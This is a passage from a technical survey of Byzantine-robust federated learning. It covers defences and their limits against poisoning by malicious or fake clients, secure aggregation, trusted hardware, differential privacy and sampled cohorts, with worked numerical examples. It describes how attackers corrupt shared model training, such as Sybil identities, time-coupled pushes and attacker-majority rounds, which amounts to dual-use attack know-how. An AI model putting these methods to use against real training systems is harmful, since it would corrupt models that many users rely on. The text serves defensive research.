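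Ergisi and colleagues got much weaker results on CIFAR-10 with 3 Byzantine clients out of 10. They combined mixing with each of five robust rules, using momentum and ten local steps per round. Against *A Little Is Enough*, all five combinations reached about 80% accuracy when clients had similar data, but only 11% to 25% when their data were very different. In another test, attackers reversed their gradients. In one round, an attacker's message was closer to an honest client's message than another honest client's was. Plain averaging with momentum withstood this attack better than any of the defences.

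Their own method, PRODIGY, also gives less weight to messages that are suspiciously alike, and it reached 57% against *A Little Is Enough* in the same setting. It has no convergence proof, and they did not test it against mimics.

### A floor for every algorithm

Better aggregation can reduce the damage but not eliminate it. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are μ-strongly convex problems on which its excess loss is at least of order δζ²/μ and its squared gradient norm is at least of order δζ². This result holds however long the algorithm runs, even if it keeps a full record of every client, whereas their earlier lower bound, of order δσ²/μ, covers only permutation-invariant algorithms.

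The proof again constructs two situations that look the same to the server. Suppose 100 clients have the loss ½(w − x)², where x is a data point. Eighty send gradients computed with x = 0, and the other 20 send gradients computed with x = 10.

- In the first situation, all 100 are honest, and the best model is w = 2.
- In the second, the 20 are Byzantine and have made up their data, so the best model is w = 0.

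In the earlier proof, the attackers took turns sending low values, and a record of who sent what would have exposed them. Here each client behaves the same way in both situations, so the server learns no more from a thousand rounds of records than from one. The safest choice is w = 1, which has an excess loss of ½ either way. The attackers can follow the protocol throughout by running the honest algorithm on false data.

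With worker momentum and a good robust rule, the squared gradient falls to the order of δζ² as training goes on, which matches this floor up to a constant factor. Momentum makes this possible by removing the error due to noise. In Allouah and colleagues' version of the proof, the squared gradient is at least ¼ · f/(n − 2f) · ζ², a floor that rises steeply as the attackers approach a majority.

### When one model fits everyone

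The floor disappears if a single model can fit every honest client's data perfectly, which may be possible when the model has far more parameters than it needs. At the best model, each honest client's own gradient is then zero, and not only their average. The honest gradients become more alike as training proceeds, and attackers lose their cover. Karimireddy and colleagues express this by replacing the constant ζ² with a limit that shrinks with the gradient:

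average squared distance from the mean gradient ≤ B² · ‖∇f‖².

They proved that worker momentum with a robust rule then converges at the same rate as with similar data, up to a constant factor, if B² is below 1/(60cδ).

This condition is demanding even with c = 1, which is far below any constant proved in the paper. If a fifth of the clients are Byzantine, B² must then be below 1/12, so a typical honest gradient could differ from the mean by at most 29% of the mean's length. Karimireddy and colleagues reply that the limit is not strict in practice, because one can choose a smaller B² and add a constant ζ² to compensate, but adding ζ² brings back the error floor.

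*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) uses a combined condition of this kind, with a constant part and a part that grows with the gradient. It points out that a constant alone cannot describe even some simple regression problems, where clients' gradients move further apart as the model moves away from its best value. The combined condition is more realistic, but the error floor vanishes only if the constant part is zero.

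The experimental support comes from MNIST, where B² fell as Karimireddy and colleagues made the network larger. Nearly every MNIST image has one correct answer. Predicting text on a phone keyboard is harder, because two people may type the same words and continue differently. No single model, however large, can predict both continuations with certainty from those words alone, so the two users' gradients need not vanish at the best model.

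### Why small personal data sets matter

Clients can differ even when their users are alike, because the true gradient of a client with few examples depends on which examples it holds. If gradients on single examples have a standard deviation of 10, a phone with 25 examples contributes a variance of 100/25, or 4, to ζ², while a hospital with 10,000 records contributes 0.01. If the phone computes its gradient on all 25 examples each time, σ² is zero, so momentum has no sampling noise to average out.

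Real differences between people add to this. One phone holds one person's language, habits and interests, while a hospital or bank pools the records of many people, so much of the individual variation averages out before an update reaches the server. Hospitals still differ in their patients and equipment, and their ζ² can be large. But an organisation can explain an unusual update to partners who know it, which one phone user among millions cannot do. When only some clients report, the changing make-up of the cohort adds further error.

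### Sharing only part of the model

The lower bound applies to a single model that must serve every client. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) instead let each client keep its own final layer, called a head. The clients jointly train only the earlier layers, which turn raw input into features. In each round, a client fits its head to its own data, computes a gradient for the shared layers, and sends the server the momentum of its gradients. The server combines these momenta with a robust rule.

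If one set of features suits all clients, the heads absorb the lasting differences, and honest clients' gradients for the shared layers become more alike. Toso and colleagues proved that the constant heterogeneity term then disappears from the error bound, provided that training starts close to the right features and the share of attackers is small enough.

When Toso and colleagues tested the method with mixing and Krum against mimics, accuracy rose from 46% to 89% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 92% on FEMNIST. The CIFAR-10 result overstates the method's advantage. Each client held only two of the ten classes and was tested on those two, so a personal head had to separate only two classes while the common model had to separate all ten.

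The remaining error shrinks only as each client gets more data. The bound on it grows with the ratio of shared parameters to examples per client. In the CIFAR-10 test, one layer alone had 102,400 weights and each client had 500 training examples, so the bound gives little information about the error in that test. It would give even less for a phone with 25 examples.

The theory also assumes that every client reports in every round with fresh data and its own momentum. A phone that took part only once could fit a new head, but it would have no earlier gradients to average. The CIFAR-10 experiments, however, sampled 50 of 100 honest clients per round, so each took part in about every second round. Toso and colleagues added exactly five attackers to each round, which kept the Byzantine share at 9% and prevented attackers from being over-represented by chance.

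## Knowing who sent what: fixed identities, fake clients and private aggregation

A client's history is useful only if the client's identifier refers to the same participant in every round. The guarantees for history-based defences therefore assume a fixed set of Byzantine clients, one identity per participant, and a server that can inspect each client's update. Organisations bound by contracts can usually meet these conditions, but operators of phone fleets often cannot, and some have deliberately given up the ability in order to protect their users' privacy.

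### Attackers who change places

The assumption of a fixed Byzantine set can still hold if malware takes over a phone halfway through training. A Byzantine client may send anything, including honest updates, so the phone counts as Byzantine in the proofs from the first round. But δ must then cover every client that is ever compromised. If attackers took over a new 1% of clients each week and lost control of the previous 1%, more than half of all clients would count as Byzantine within a year.

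The phone's earlier honest reports also help the attacker. In the running example, a server with a threshold of 40√t catches a steady push of one standard deviation at the 17th report. If the phone had first sent 10,000 honest reports, the threshold would have risen to 4,000, and the attacker could send about 400 harmful reports before crossing it. Resetting the records at regular intervals, as SafeguardSGD does, limits this advantage.

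With worker momentum, a phone continues to send corrupted values after it is repaired, because it keeps its contaminated average. If malware left the stored momentum at −1,000 and β = 0.99, the phone would have to take part in about 460 more rounds before the malware's contribution shrank to −10.

Karimireddy and colleagues remark that no algorithm can converge if a different set of clients can be Byzantine in every round. In the example behind their lower bound, a record of who sent what would have exposed the attackers, because only they ever sent low values. But if attackers could take over a new set of clients each round, they would spread the low values across all the clients, and every client's record would look honest.

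Dorfman, Yehya and Levy (2024), in *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, asked how many changes a defence can survive. Their method, DynaBRO, reduces the noise within a single round instead of across rounds. If each client averaged thousands of gradients at the same model, attackers would have almost no cover, but the computation would cost thousands of times as much. DynaBRO gets the same result in expectation for far less:

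1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on.
2. Each client computes 2^J gradients at the current model. It sends the first one, the average of the first half, and the average of them all.
3. The server applies a robust rule to each of these three sets separately, which gives ĝ₀, ĝ_{J−1} and ĝ_J.
4. It takes a step against ĝ₀ + 2^J(ĝ_J − ĝ_{J−1}).

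The correction for a given J has probability 1/2^J and weight 2^J, so each one counts once in expectation. In their sum, the intermediate terms cancel and only the aggregate with the most gradients remains. For a run of 10,000 rounds, that aggregate uses 8,192 gradients per client, although a client computes only about 13 per round on average. In the running example, the median's error at w = 1 is about 3.2, which reverses the step. With averages over 8,192 gradients, attackers who stay one standard deviation from the honest mean can cause an error of only about 0.04.

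DynaBRO carries no client's history from one round to the next, so the Byzantine set can change freely between rounds. A change does harm only if it happens while clients are computing the gradients for a round, because a client's average then mixes honest and Byzantine values. To limit this harm, the server drops the correction if ĝ_J and ĝ_{J−1} are further apart than noise in honest gradients could make them. Dorfman and colleagues proved that training still converges if the number of rounds with such a change grows more slowly than the total number of rounds, T. If there are at most about √T of these rounds (100 in 10,000, ignoring constants), training converges at nearly the same rate as with a fixed Byzantine set.

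Dorfman and colleagues also constructed an attack that can defeat worker momentum with about √T changes to the set of Byzantine clients. In their tests on MNIST, 8 of 17 clients sent reversed gradients, and a new random set of clients became Byzantine every K rounds. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked at K = 20. DynaBRO's accuracy stayed stable even at K = 5, using the same total number of gradients. However, in a CIFAR-10 test with few Byzantine clients at a time, momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO.

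A defence that stores nothing between rounds would suit phones, but the proof assumes that honest clients have similar data and that their noise is bounded. A phone with 25 examples cannot supply 8,192 independent gradients, and reusing its examples does not reduce ζ².

### Fake clients

Every guarantee so far assumes a limit on the share of identities that are Byzantine, but one attacker can hold many identities. An attacker with one identity among 1,000 honest clients is harmless to most robust rules, but an attacker with 1,001 identities has a majority. This is the Sybil attack that FoolsGold tries to detect. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (2024) points out that systems which let participants join and leave freely are inherently open to it. Fake clients also save the attacker money. According to *Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*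 (2025), the success of data poisoning grows in proportion to the number of clients the attacker controls, so poisoning a large system through real clients is expensive.

*Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) tested such attacks on a model for hospitals. Krum withstood the attacks while fake clients were a minority, but all three robust rules in the test failed once fake clients were at least half of the participants. FoolsGold wrongly reduced the weight of the honest hospitals when each fake client added its own noise, because the fake clients then resembled one another less than the hospitals did.

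Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification. This solves the problem of fake clients when the participants are contracted organisations, such as hospitals. Each partner receives one key, and the server accepts one update per key in each round. To submit ten updates in a round, an attacker would have to convince the other partners and their lawyers that ten fake hospitals were real. A registered hospital can still send harmful updates, but only one per round.

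*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's system for phones, in which devices should take part anonymously, which rules out checking a user's identity. The system instead uses Android's remote attestation to check that the device and the app are genuine. The paper claims only "some protection" against poisoning by compromised devices.

Attestation can block a script that pretends to be a million phones, but it doesn't detect whether one person owns a thousand real ones. It therefore makes each fake client cost money without limiting their number. Gboard's Japanese model had 35.5 million available devices, so an attacker would have needed to add about 360,000 to control 1% of the total. Few attackers could buy that many phones, though infecting existing phones with malware might be cheaper.

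A genuine app can still send a corrupted update. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extends the check to the training itself. In its system, called Sentinel, a protected part of the device's processor records which steps the training code takes and how it uses the data, weights and gradients. It signs the record together with a number that the server issues for that round, so the device cannot reuse an old record. The server rejects the update if the record does not match the expected program. Sentinel ran with low overhead on Raspberry Pi computers, but it does not directly defend against someone with physical access who manipulates the device's inputs. An attacker who types nonsense into a phone's keyboard would pass every check, because the phone would compute a correct gradient on false data.

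*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) mentions another countermeasure, limiting how many new clients can join per round. In the Japanese Gboard run, an average of about 2,800 of the 6,500 devices in each round were contributing for the first time, so a strict limit would have turned away many honest users.

Cryptography can at least stop a phone from sending two updates in one round while keeping its owner anonymous. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes group signatures with controlled linkability. Each signature proves that the sender belongs to the group, and the server can tell that two signatures came from the same member only if they share a context, such as one round. If the context were the whole training run, the server could keep a record of each phone under a pseudonym, but this would link everything that phone sent. Someone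 would still have to ensure that each person joined the group only once.

### What private aggregation hides

When the clients are organisations, the server can often see which client sent each update, because organisations usually trust the party that runs the server. Secure aggregation is for cases where clients do not trust the server with their updates.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026) explains that the original protocol for federated learning uses random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients hold the values 3, 5 and 4. The first two agree on a random number, 20, which the first adds to its value and the second subtracts. The first and third do the same with 7, and the second and third with 11. The server receives 30, −4 and −14, which add up to the correct total, 12. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps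 around at a large number, so each masked value on its own looks completely random.

If the third client replaces its 4 with −900, the server sees a total of −892 and cannot tell which client is responsible. It cannot take a median or run Krum either, because both need the individual values. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) says it is unclear whether robust rules can work with existing protocols, which mainly compute sums. Worker momentum does not solve the problem, because plain averaging of the clients' momenta is the same as server momentum, which has no effect on an attack that pushes steadily in one direction.

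Shuffling hides less, because an intermediary only removes the senders' names and passes on the round's updates in random order. The server can then use a median or Krum, but not ByzantineSGD, SafeguardSGD or FLDetector, which have to link each client's updates across rounds. Worker momentum still works, because each client stores its own, but it weakens the anonymity. At β = 0.99, if clients have similar data, a client's new momentum is about ten times closer to its own previous one than to another client's. A server could use this to link each client's messages again.

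Fake clients can also defeat the privacy of secure aggregation. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an operator who combines one real user with many simulated users that all hold zero, so the sum equals the real user's value.

### Enforcing a clip that the server cannot see

Karimireddy and colleagues describe centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation, since one pass only requires a sum. The server can send out the centre v, let each client clip its own difference from v, and sum the results securely. This works if every client is honest, but a malicious client can skip the clipping. In the earlier example with a guess of 0.8 and a radius of 0.5, clipping kept the output at 0.86. If the fifth client submits its difference of −9.8 unclipped, the output is −1, the same as the plain average.

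The claim therefore holds only if something other than the client enforces the limit. For example, a client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its hidden vector has length at most τ without revealing anything else about it. Such a proof is enough for centred clipping. Even when the server does the clipping, a Byzantine client can make its clipped difference any vector of length up to τ, so it gains nothing by choosing that vector directly.

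Such proofs now take less work. In *EIFFeL* (2021), the server can choose any public test that applies to one update at a time, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) compares EIFFeL with later protocols that check only an update's length or its largest entry. Some of these must abandon the sum when they detect cheating, and another needs 9 to 13 exchanges of messages for 1,000 clients.

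Armadillo needs three exchanges and completes the sum even if some clients cheat. Clients encrypt their vectors, the server adds up the encrypted vectors, and a committee of clients helps it decrypt the total. Malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their inputs within the permitted range. The experiments allow for at most 5% corrupt clients and 5% dropouts. Armadillo assumes that each client has a registered cryptographic key, so someone still has to decide who may register.

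Another option is to divide each update between several servers. In *PRECAD* (2021), two servers each hold a random-looking share of the update and together check its length against a fixed limit, which detects a client that did not clip. The servers in *SLVR* (2025) can go further by comparing an update's length with the median length and testing the update on other clients' data. These schemes fail if the servers collude. Ma and colleagues object that real deployments use a single server, and that one organisation can rarely keep several servers isolated from each other.

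Limiting the length of raw gradients does not stop a time-coupled attack, but limiting the length of worker momenta works much better, as the running example showed. Centred clipping of momenta, with proofs of length, could therefore resist the attack without revealing any individual update to the server. But each client would have to store its momentum and return often enough to build it up.

### Trusted hardware

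In Google's newer system for Gboard, the server computes the gradients from encrypted data that phones upload. Daly and colleagues report that only approved programs can decrypt the data. These programs run inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a server's processor that the operator cannot inspect. Before uploading, the phone checks that a public log lists the programs that may use its data.

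A malicious phone in this system can only supply false data. It cannot send an arbitrary vector or skip clipping. This limits attackers considerably, but it does not prevent the attack used in the lower bound for heterogeneous data, where attackers run the honest algorithm on made-up data.

The protected program can also process uploads one at a time, so it could apply a median or keep a record of each upload without revealing any of them to the operator. However, Google designed the system to protect users' data, and the threat model of Eichner and colleagues does not cover protecting the model from users.

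Records would also be large and short-lived. The largest model that Google has trained this way has ten million parameters. At that size, keeping one model-sized record for each of the 17.8 million uploads in the Japanese run would take about 700 terabytes. The decryption keys expire, after 30 days in one example, so the program could not decrypt old uploads later to extend a record.

All of this depends on the hardware. Eichner and colleagues exclude from their threat model physical attacks, processor flaws and side channels, such as memory access patterns that leak information. Gascón and Raykova note in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (2026) that researchers regularly find new side channels. Their system therefore runs secure aggregation inside the protected hardware, so that an individual's data would not be exposed even if the hardware's protection were broken. Google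 is using this system to collect statistics about phone safety features. If Google used the same design for training, the protected program would again receive only a sum, and this would again conflict with robust rules.

### Differential privacy and repeated participation

Even if nobody sees the individual updates, the finished model can reveal something about a user. User-level differential privacy limits this by requiring that the published results would be almost as likely without any one user's data. The number ε limits how much the likelihood can differ, and smaller values give stronger protection. According to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024), all future Gboard language models trained on user data must satisfy differential privacy. The models then in use had ε values from 0.994 to 13.69.

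The usual method is to clip each user's contribution and add enough noise to hide any single contribution. Robust rules can need far more noise than an average because one client can change their output more. If 13 of 25 clients send +1 and 12 send −1, switching one client from +1 to −1 moves the median from +1 to −1 but lowers the average by 0.08.

Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, combine client momentum, a robust rule and privacy. In their method, ByzULDP, each client clips its gradients and sends its momentum mᵢ to a trusted server. The server moves every momentum towards the previous noisy aggregate R,

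Mᵢ = bR + (1 − b)mᵢ,

where b is between 0 and 1. It then takes the trimmed mean of the Mᵢ and adds noise. This step multiplies the influence of any one client by 1 − b, so the server can reduce the noise by the same factor. Without it, the part of the error bound due to privacy noise would grow without limit in long training runs.

Xiang and colleagues also proved a lower bound. Apart from a logarithmic factor, no method with this kind of privacy can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of

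δζ² + dζ²/(ε²n²),

where d is the number of parameters. The first term is the floor due to heterogeneity. The second is the price of privacy, and it falls with the square of the number of clients. A large fleet can therefore afford this protection more easily than 20 hospitals can, provided that its devices report every round as the theorem for ByzULDP assumes.

Xiang and colleagues compared four robust aggregation rules within ByzULDP, in tests with 1,000 clients, 250 of them Byzantine. Only the trimmed mean and centred clipping reached a useful accuracy under privacy noise, and the trimmed mean did better. With the other two, the geometric and coordinate-wise medians, the noise did not shrink as the number of clients grew.

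Clients who do not trust the server can add the noise themselves, as in the double-momentum method of Islamov and colleagues. The method's privacy guarantee covers a single training example, not everything that one person contributed. Noise from the clients also makes honest messages less alike, which makes malicious ones harder to detect.

Momentum does not increase the noise needed in ByzULDP, because an average of clipped gradients is never longer than the clipping limit. The noise does increase with the number of rounds, because every client reports in every round. With the other settings unchanged, 100 times as many rounds require noise with ten times the standard deviation.

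Gboard's figures show the same effect. Daly and colleagues calculated that, for the same privacy guarantee over 5,000 rounds, the older system needed a noise level of 9.54 and the newer one 5.16. The newer system uses each device's data fewer times and at longer intervals. A history-based defence would need many more reports from each device, so it would need more noise for the same privacy.

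## Devices that return rarely, and rounds that attackers dominate

When only some clients report in each round, history-based defences face two obstacles. A client may return too late for its earlier updates to be useful, or never return. The cohort, which is the group of clients that the server samples for one round, may also contain more attackers than honest clients. These obstacles depend on different quantities, although papers on partial participation often treat them as one problem. The lack of useful history gets worse as the population grows, while attacker-majority rounds become rarer as the cohort grows. Phone training samples cohorts of thousands from populations of millions, so the server has almost no useful history for each device, but attackers would very rarely outnumber honest clients in a round by chance.

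### How often a device returns

Suppose a server samples 1,000 of 10 million phones at random in each of 5,000 rounds. Each phone then takes part 0.5 times on average. About 61% of the phones never take part, 30% take part once, and 9% take part twice or more. The average gap between visits is 10,000 rounds, twice the length of the training run. Worker momentum with β = 0.9 averages over roughly the last 10 rounds, and only about one phone in 1,000 returns within that window. With β = 0.99, the window is about 100 rounds, and about one phone in 100 returns within it.

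Phones return more often in smaller populations. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that the populations for Gboard's language models ranged from 0.8 million to 16.6 million devices. With one million devices and 6,500 in each round, a device takes part every 154 rounds on average, or about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. That gap is still longer than the window at β = 0.99.

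Researchers therefore try to make cross-device algorithms stateless, so that they do not rely on anything a client kept from an earlier round. A stateful algorithm can still run on clients that rarely return, but it loses its advantage. Tian and colleagues give the example of FedDyn, which stores a correction on each client to cope with differences between clients' data. If each client takes part only once, FedDyn turns into FedProx, a simpler method that stores nothing on clients. Worker momentum has the same weakness. A client's first momentum is its first gradient, so if no client returns, the server receives plain stochastic gradients and the robust rule is its only defence.

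### Why a few visits reveal little

Using records more cleverly would not solve this. In the example used to prove the lower bound for permutation-invariant algorithms, either all clients were honest and sent a low value 4% of the time, or 24% of clients were Byzantine and sent all the low values. A server with records from 100 rounds could distinguish the two situations.

After six visits, however, only about 22% of the clients in the honest situation would have sent a low value. The 24% who are Byzantine are numerous enough to produce exactly the same pattern of records. A server that sees no device more than six times therefore cannot distinguish the two situations, whatever it stores. The argument extends to any number of visits. If no device sends more than k gradients, we can set the probability of a low value to δ/k, and the unavoidable error for every algorithm is then at least of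 order

δσ²/(kμ).

Twenty visits could thus reduce the error by a factor of about 20 at most, and a single visit gives no reduction.

A server that sees each device only once also cannot separate gradient noise from heterogeneity, so both give attackers cover.

### Out-of-date memory and its cost

Even the phones that do return bring back old information. In the running example with loss ½w², suppose that a phone first takes part when w = 50 and stores a momentum of 50. When it returns, w has fallen to 1. With β = 0.9, the phone sends

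0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 1 = 45.1,

although the correct gradient is now 1. Another honest phone may have stored its momentum when w was 10 and would send 9.1. This is the problem of staleness: old momenta make honest clients disagree more, when the purpose of momentum was to make them agree. A phone could instead reduce the weight of its memory for every round it missed, but after hundreds of rounds almost nothing would remain and it would again send a plain gradient.

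The server could store the momenta itself and use them while the phones are away. Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada (2026) build a defence on this idea in *Delayed Momentum Aggregation*, but they note that a stored momentum substitutes well for a fresh gradient only if the delay is not too large. They also acknowledge that memory could become a concern at scale. For a model with ten million parameters, one momentum vector takes 40 MB at four bytes per parameter, so storing one for each of 25 organisations takes 1 GB, and storing one for each of 10 million phones takes 400 TB. Storing vectors only for phones that have taken part would still take about 157 TB by the end of the run in the example above.

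A large company could afford the disks to store the vectors, but the server would have to read hundreds of terabytes in every round to compute a median over all of them, and most would be thousands of rounds old. The server would also have to link each update to a device, which secure aggregation prevents.

### When attackers outnumber honest clients

Attacker-majority rounds are mainly a problem for small cohorts. Suppose that 5 of 25 clients are Byzantine and the server includes each client in a round with probability 0.1, so the average cohort has 2.5 clients. Attackers then outnumber honest clients in 7.4% of rounds, including the 5.0% in which only attackers take part. The chance of at least one attacker-majority round within 50 rounds is 98%.

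*ToFi* (Xia, Tao and Li, 2021) describes the same danger for a server that samples 10 clients from a pool of 100 that includes 20 malicious ones. Attackers have a majority in only about 0.4% of rounds, but the chance that they have one at least once in 500 rounds is about 86%.

A single attacker-majority round can ruin training, because a robust rule cannot identify which group is honest. In the running example, suppose w = 1, the step size is 0.1 and attackers with a majority all send −9,000. The median is then −9,000, and w jumps to 901. With no further attacks or noise, w would shrink by a tenth each round and take 58 rounds to fall below 2. In the group of 25 clients, the chance of avoiding another attacker-majority round for that long is about 1%. A neural network may not recover at all. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) warn in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation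 Can Be Achieved at Once* that one round of communication can destroy the whole training.

Worker momentum does not help in rounds that attackers dominate, since attackers can send any vector in place of their momentum. Centred clipping limits the damage, because even a cohort made up entirely of attackers can move the aggregate by at most the clipping radius in one pass. But the radius must be small enough that a step of that size does not ruin the model.

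Otsuka and colleagues tested 25 clients, 20% of them Byzantine, with 10% of all clients taking part in each round. They trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 with centred clipping. Federated averaging collapsed during the first pass through the data, both with and without client momentum. In a test on MNIST with half of the clients in each round, attackers first outnumbered honest clients in the third pass. At that participation rate, this happens in only about one round in 2,200.

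### How large a cohort must be

Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, worked out how many clients a server has to sample to avoid this. They studied FedRo, which is federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. In each round, the server draws n̂ of the n clients at random, and its robust rule can tolerate up to b̂ Byzantine clients among them. In the whole population, b clients are Byzantine. With probability at least p, no cohort in T rounds contains more than b̂ attackers if

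n̂ ≥ ln(T/(1 − p)) / D(b̂/n̂, b/n),

or if every client takes part. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

D(a, δ) = a · ln(a/δ) + (1 − a) · ln((1 − a)/(1 − δ)).

The formula comes from a standard bound on random samples. If a share δ of the population is Byzantine, the chance that attackers make up a share a or more of the cohort is at most e^(−n̂D), which falls exponentially as the cohort grows. Over T rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is at most T times that bound, and setting this product equal to 1 − p gives the condition.

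If 20% of clients are attackers, we may want 99% confidence that they stay below half of every cohort for 10,000 rounds. The logarithm of 10,000/0.01 is 13.8 and D(0.5, 0.2) is 0.223, so each cohort must have about 13.8/0.223 ≈ 62 clients. For a limit of 40%, D is only 0.105, and the cohort must have about 130 clients. The table gives cohort sizes for other shares, rounded up.

| Attackers in the population | Cohort that keeps them below 50% | Cohort that keeps them below 40% |
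|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 25 |
| 10% | 28 | 45 |
| 20% | 62 | 133 |
| 30% | 159 | 612 |
| 40% | 677 | impossible |

The formula gives a somewhat larger cohort than necessary. With 20% attackers, an exact calculation would allow a little over 50 clients instead of 62. Training for 100 times as many rounds would raise the formula's 62 only to 83. Allouah and colleagues also proved that much smaller cohorts fail, but in this example their proof covers only cohorts of fewer than five clients.

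The size of the population affects the condition only through the share of attackers, so a cohort of 62 is enough for 10,000 phones or for 10 million. For 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, the formula requires every client to take part. That is stricter than necessary, because any cohort of 11 or more would have an honest majority.

Otsuka and colleagues object that this analysis requires participation rates too high for efficient communication. The objection is fair for small groups, but 62 out of 10 million phones is a participation rate of only 0.0006%.

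### What FedRo guarantees

If no cohort contains more than b̂ attackers, Allouah and colleagues can bound the average squared gradient over the run. Each client takes K local steps per round. Leaving out constants and two terms that vanish faster, the bound is

√( (LΔ/(n̂T)) · (σ²/K + rζ²) ) + κ(σ²/K + ζ²),

where L, Δ and κ are, as before, the smoothness of the loss, the initial excess loss and the rule's worst ratio of squared error to honest variance. The number r is close to 1 when the cohort is a tiny part of the population and close to 0 when nearly everyone takes part. It accounts for the error that arises because each cohort holds different data.

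The term under the square root is roughly what federated averaging would give without attackers, and it shrinks with more rounds or larger cohorts. The last term comes from the attackers and does not shrink over time. It contains both σ² and ζ², whereas worker momentum would leave only ζ². Allouah and colleagues decided against momentum because a client may be selected in only a few rounds when the population is much larger than the cohort. They leave open whether a federated method can remove the noise term σ². The argument above about records rules this out for devices that send a single stochastic gradient and never return.

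Local steps partly make up for the missing momentum. If the steps are small, the model hardly moves during a visit, so averaging the K gradients divides the noise variance by K, much as a batch K times larger would. Unlike momentum, this needs no memory between visits, but the client has to compute K gradients. It also has no effect on ζ², which is large when each phone holds only a few examples. An earlier analysis by Data and Diggavi (2021) gave an error that grows with K and assumed that attackers make up less than a third of every cohort.

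Larger cohorts reduce κ, but with diminishing returns. When a cohort is barely large enough, the robust rule must tolerate attackers making up almost half of it, and no rule does this well. The lowest possible κ for f attackers among n clients is f/(n − 2f) (see the first section). The table applies this formula to the example with 20% attackers, 10,000 rounds and 99% confidence.

| Cohort | Attackers the rule must tolerate | Lowest possible κ |
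|---|---|---|
| 71 | 34 (48%) | 11 |
| 231 | 81 (35%) | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 270 (27%) | 0.59 |
| 6,500 | 1,473 (23%) | 0.41 |

Allouah and colleagues derive the first two cohort sizes from their theory. With 71 clients, a safe setting for b̂ is certain to exist. With 231 or more, the error due to attackers is within a constant factor of the best possible. The lowest κ for a cohort with exactly 20% attackers is 0.33, so even an unlimited cohort would improve on 231 clients by a factor of only about 3.5. But an operator who samples just enough clients to prevent a Byzantine majority gets a very weak guarantee.

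### Experiments with sampled cohorts

Allouah and colleagues looked for the minimum cohort size in practice by training a small image-recognition network on FEMNIST for 500 rounds. Thirty of the 150 clients were Byzantine, and the server combined nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than about 30 clients. Their formula gives a minimum of 57, which was again higher than necessary.

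The experiment assumed that the model cannot recover from a round that attackers win. Whenever a cohort contained more attackers than the rule could tolerate, the attackers set every parameter of the model to zero. In a network of this type, every hidden unit then outputs zero, and the gradients of all the weights are zero. Only the biases in the last layer can still change, so the model can learn how common each character is but nothing about the images. Attackers with a majority could do this to a trimmed mean. The result therefore measures how often attackers win a round and provides little information about recovery from milder damage.

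For tests with 15 Byzantine clients out of 150, the formula gave cohorts of 26 for 500 rounds on FEMNIST and 29 for 1,500 rounds on CIFAR-10. The rule had to tolerate 11 and 13 attackers respectively, which as a share of the cohort is more than four times the attackers' 10% share of the population. Allouah and colleagues tested these settings against four attacks, including *A Little Is Enough* and the mimic attack. They also varied the number of local steps from 5 to 35, with 30 Byzantine clients on FEMNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10. More steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks, as the theory predicts.

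### Large cohorts and large populations

If 20% of phones are Byzantine and each round uses 1,000 phones, the chance of a Byzantine majority in any one round is below 10⁻⁹⁰. Even if 41% of all phones were Byzantine, cohorts of that size would keep an honest majority in all 10,000 rounds of a training run with 99% confidence. For Gboard's cohorts of 6,500, the figure is 46%. In a large phone system, chance alone will therefore almost never give attackers a majority in a round unless they already make up close to half of all phones.

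Experiments with 25 clients, of which two or three take part in each round, create the opposite conditions. Attackers often dominate rounds, but an honest client returns after 10 rounds on average, when its momentum may still be useful. Success in such a test does not show that a defence would work when clients return after 10,000 rounds.

Increasing the cohort size also shortens the gaps between a device's rounds, but operators can increase it only to a limited extent. For an average gap of 10 rounds in a population of 10 million, the server would have to sample a million phones every round. A larger cohort does not stop a time-coupled attack either, because the honest gradients vary just as much.

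### Which devices are available

These calculations assume that the server samples clients uniformly at random, which is not how phones work. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) explains that a phone trains only when it meets local conditions, such as being idle, charging and connected to an unmetered network. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) contrasts this with training in a data centre, where an operator can go through the data in a fixed cycle.

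Many people charge their phones at night, so the available devices change with the time of day and the time zone. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz and colleagues describe how this can bias training. Phones available only at the busiest times may contribute too little because each has a small chance of selection, as may those available only at the quietest times, when too few are connected to start a round. The honest mean can also shift during the day as different users come online, which makes the previous aggregate a poorer starting guess for centred clipping.

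Attackers can exploit the conditions by keeping their phones charged and connected all day. If they make up a share δ of all devices and are r times as likely as honest devices to take part, their expected share of the participants is

rδ/(rδ + 1 − δ),

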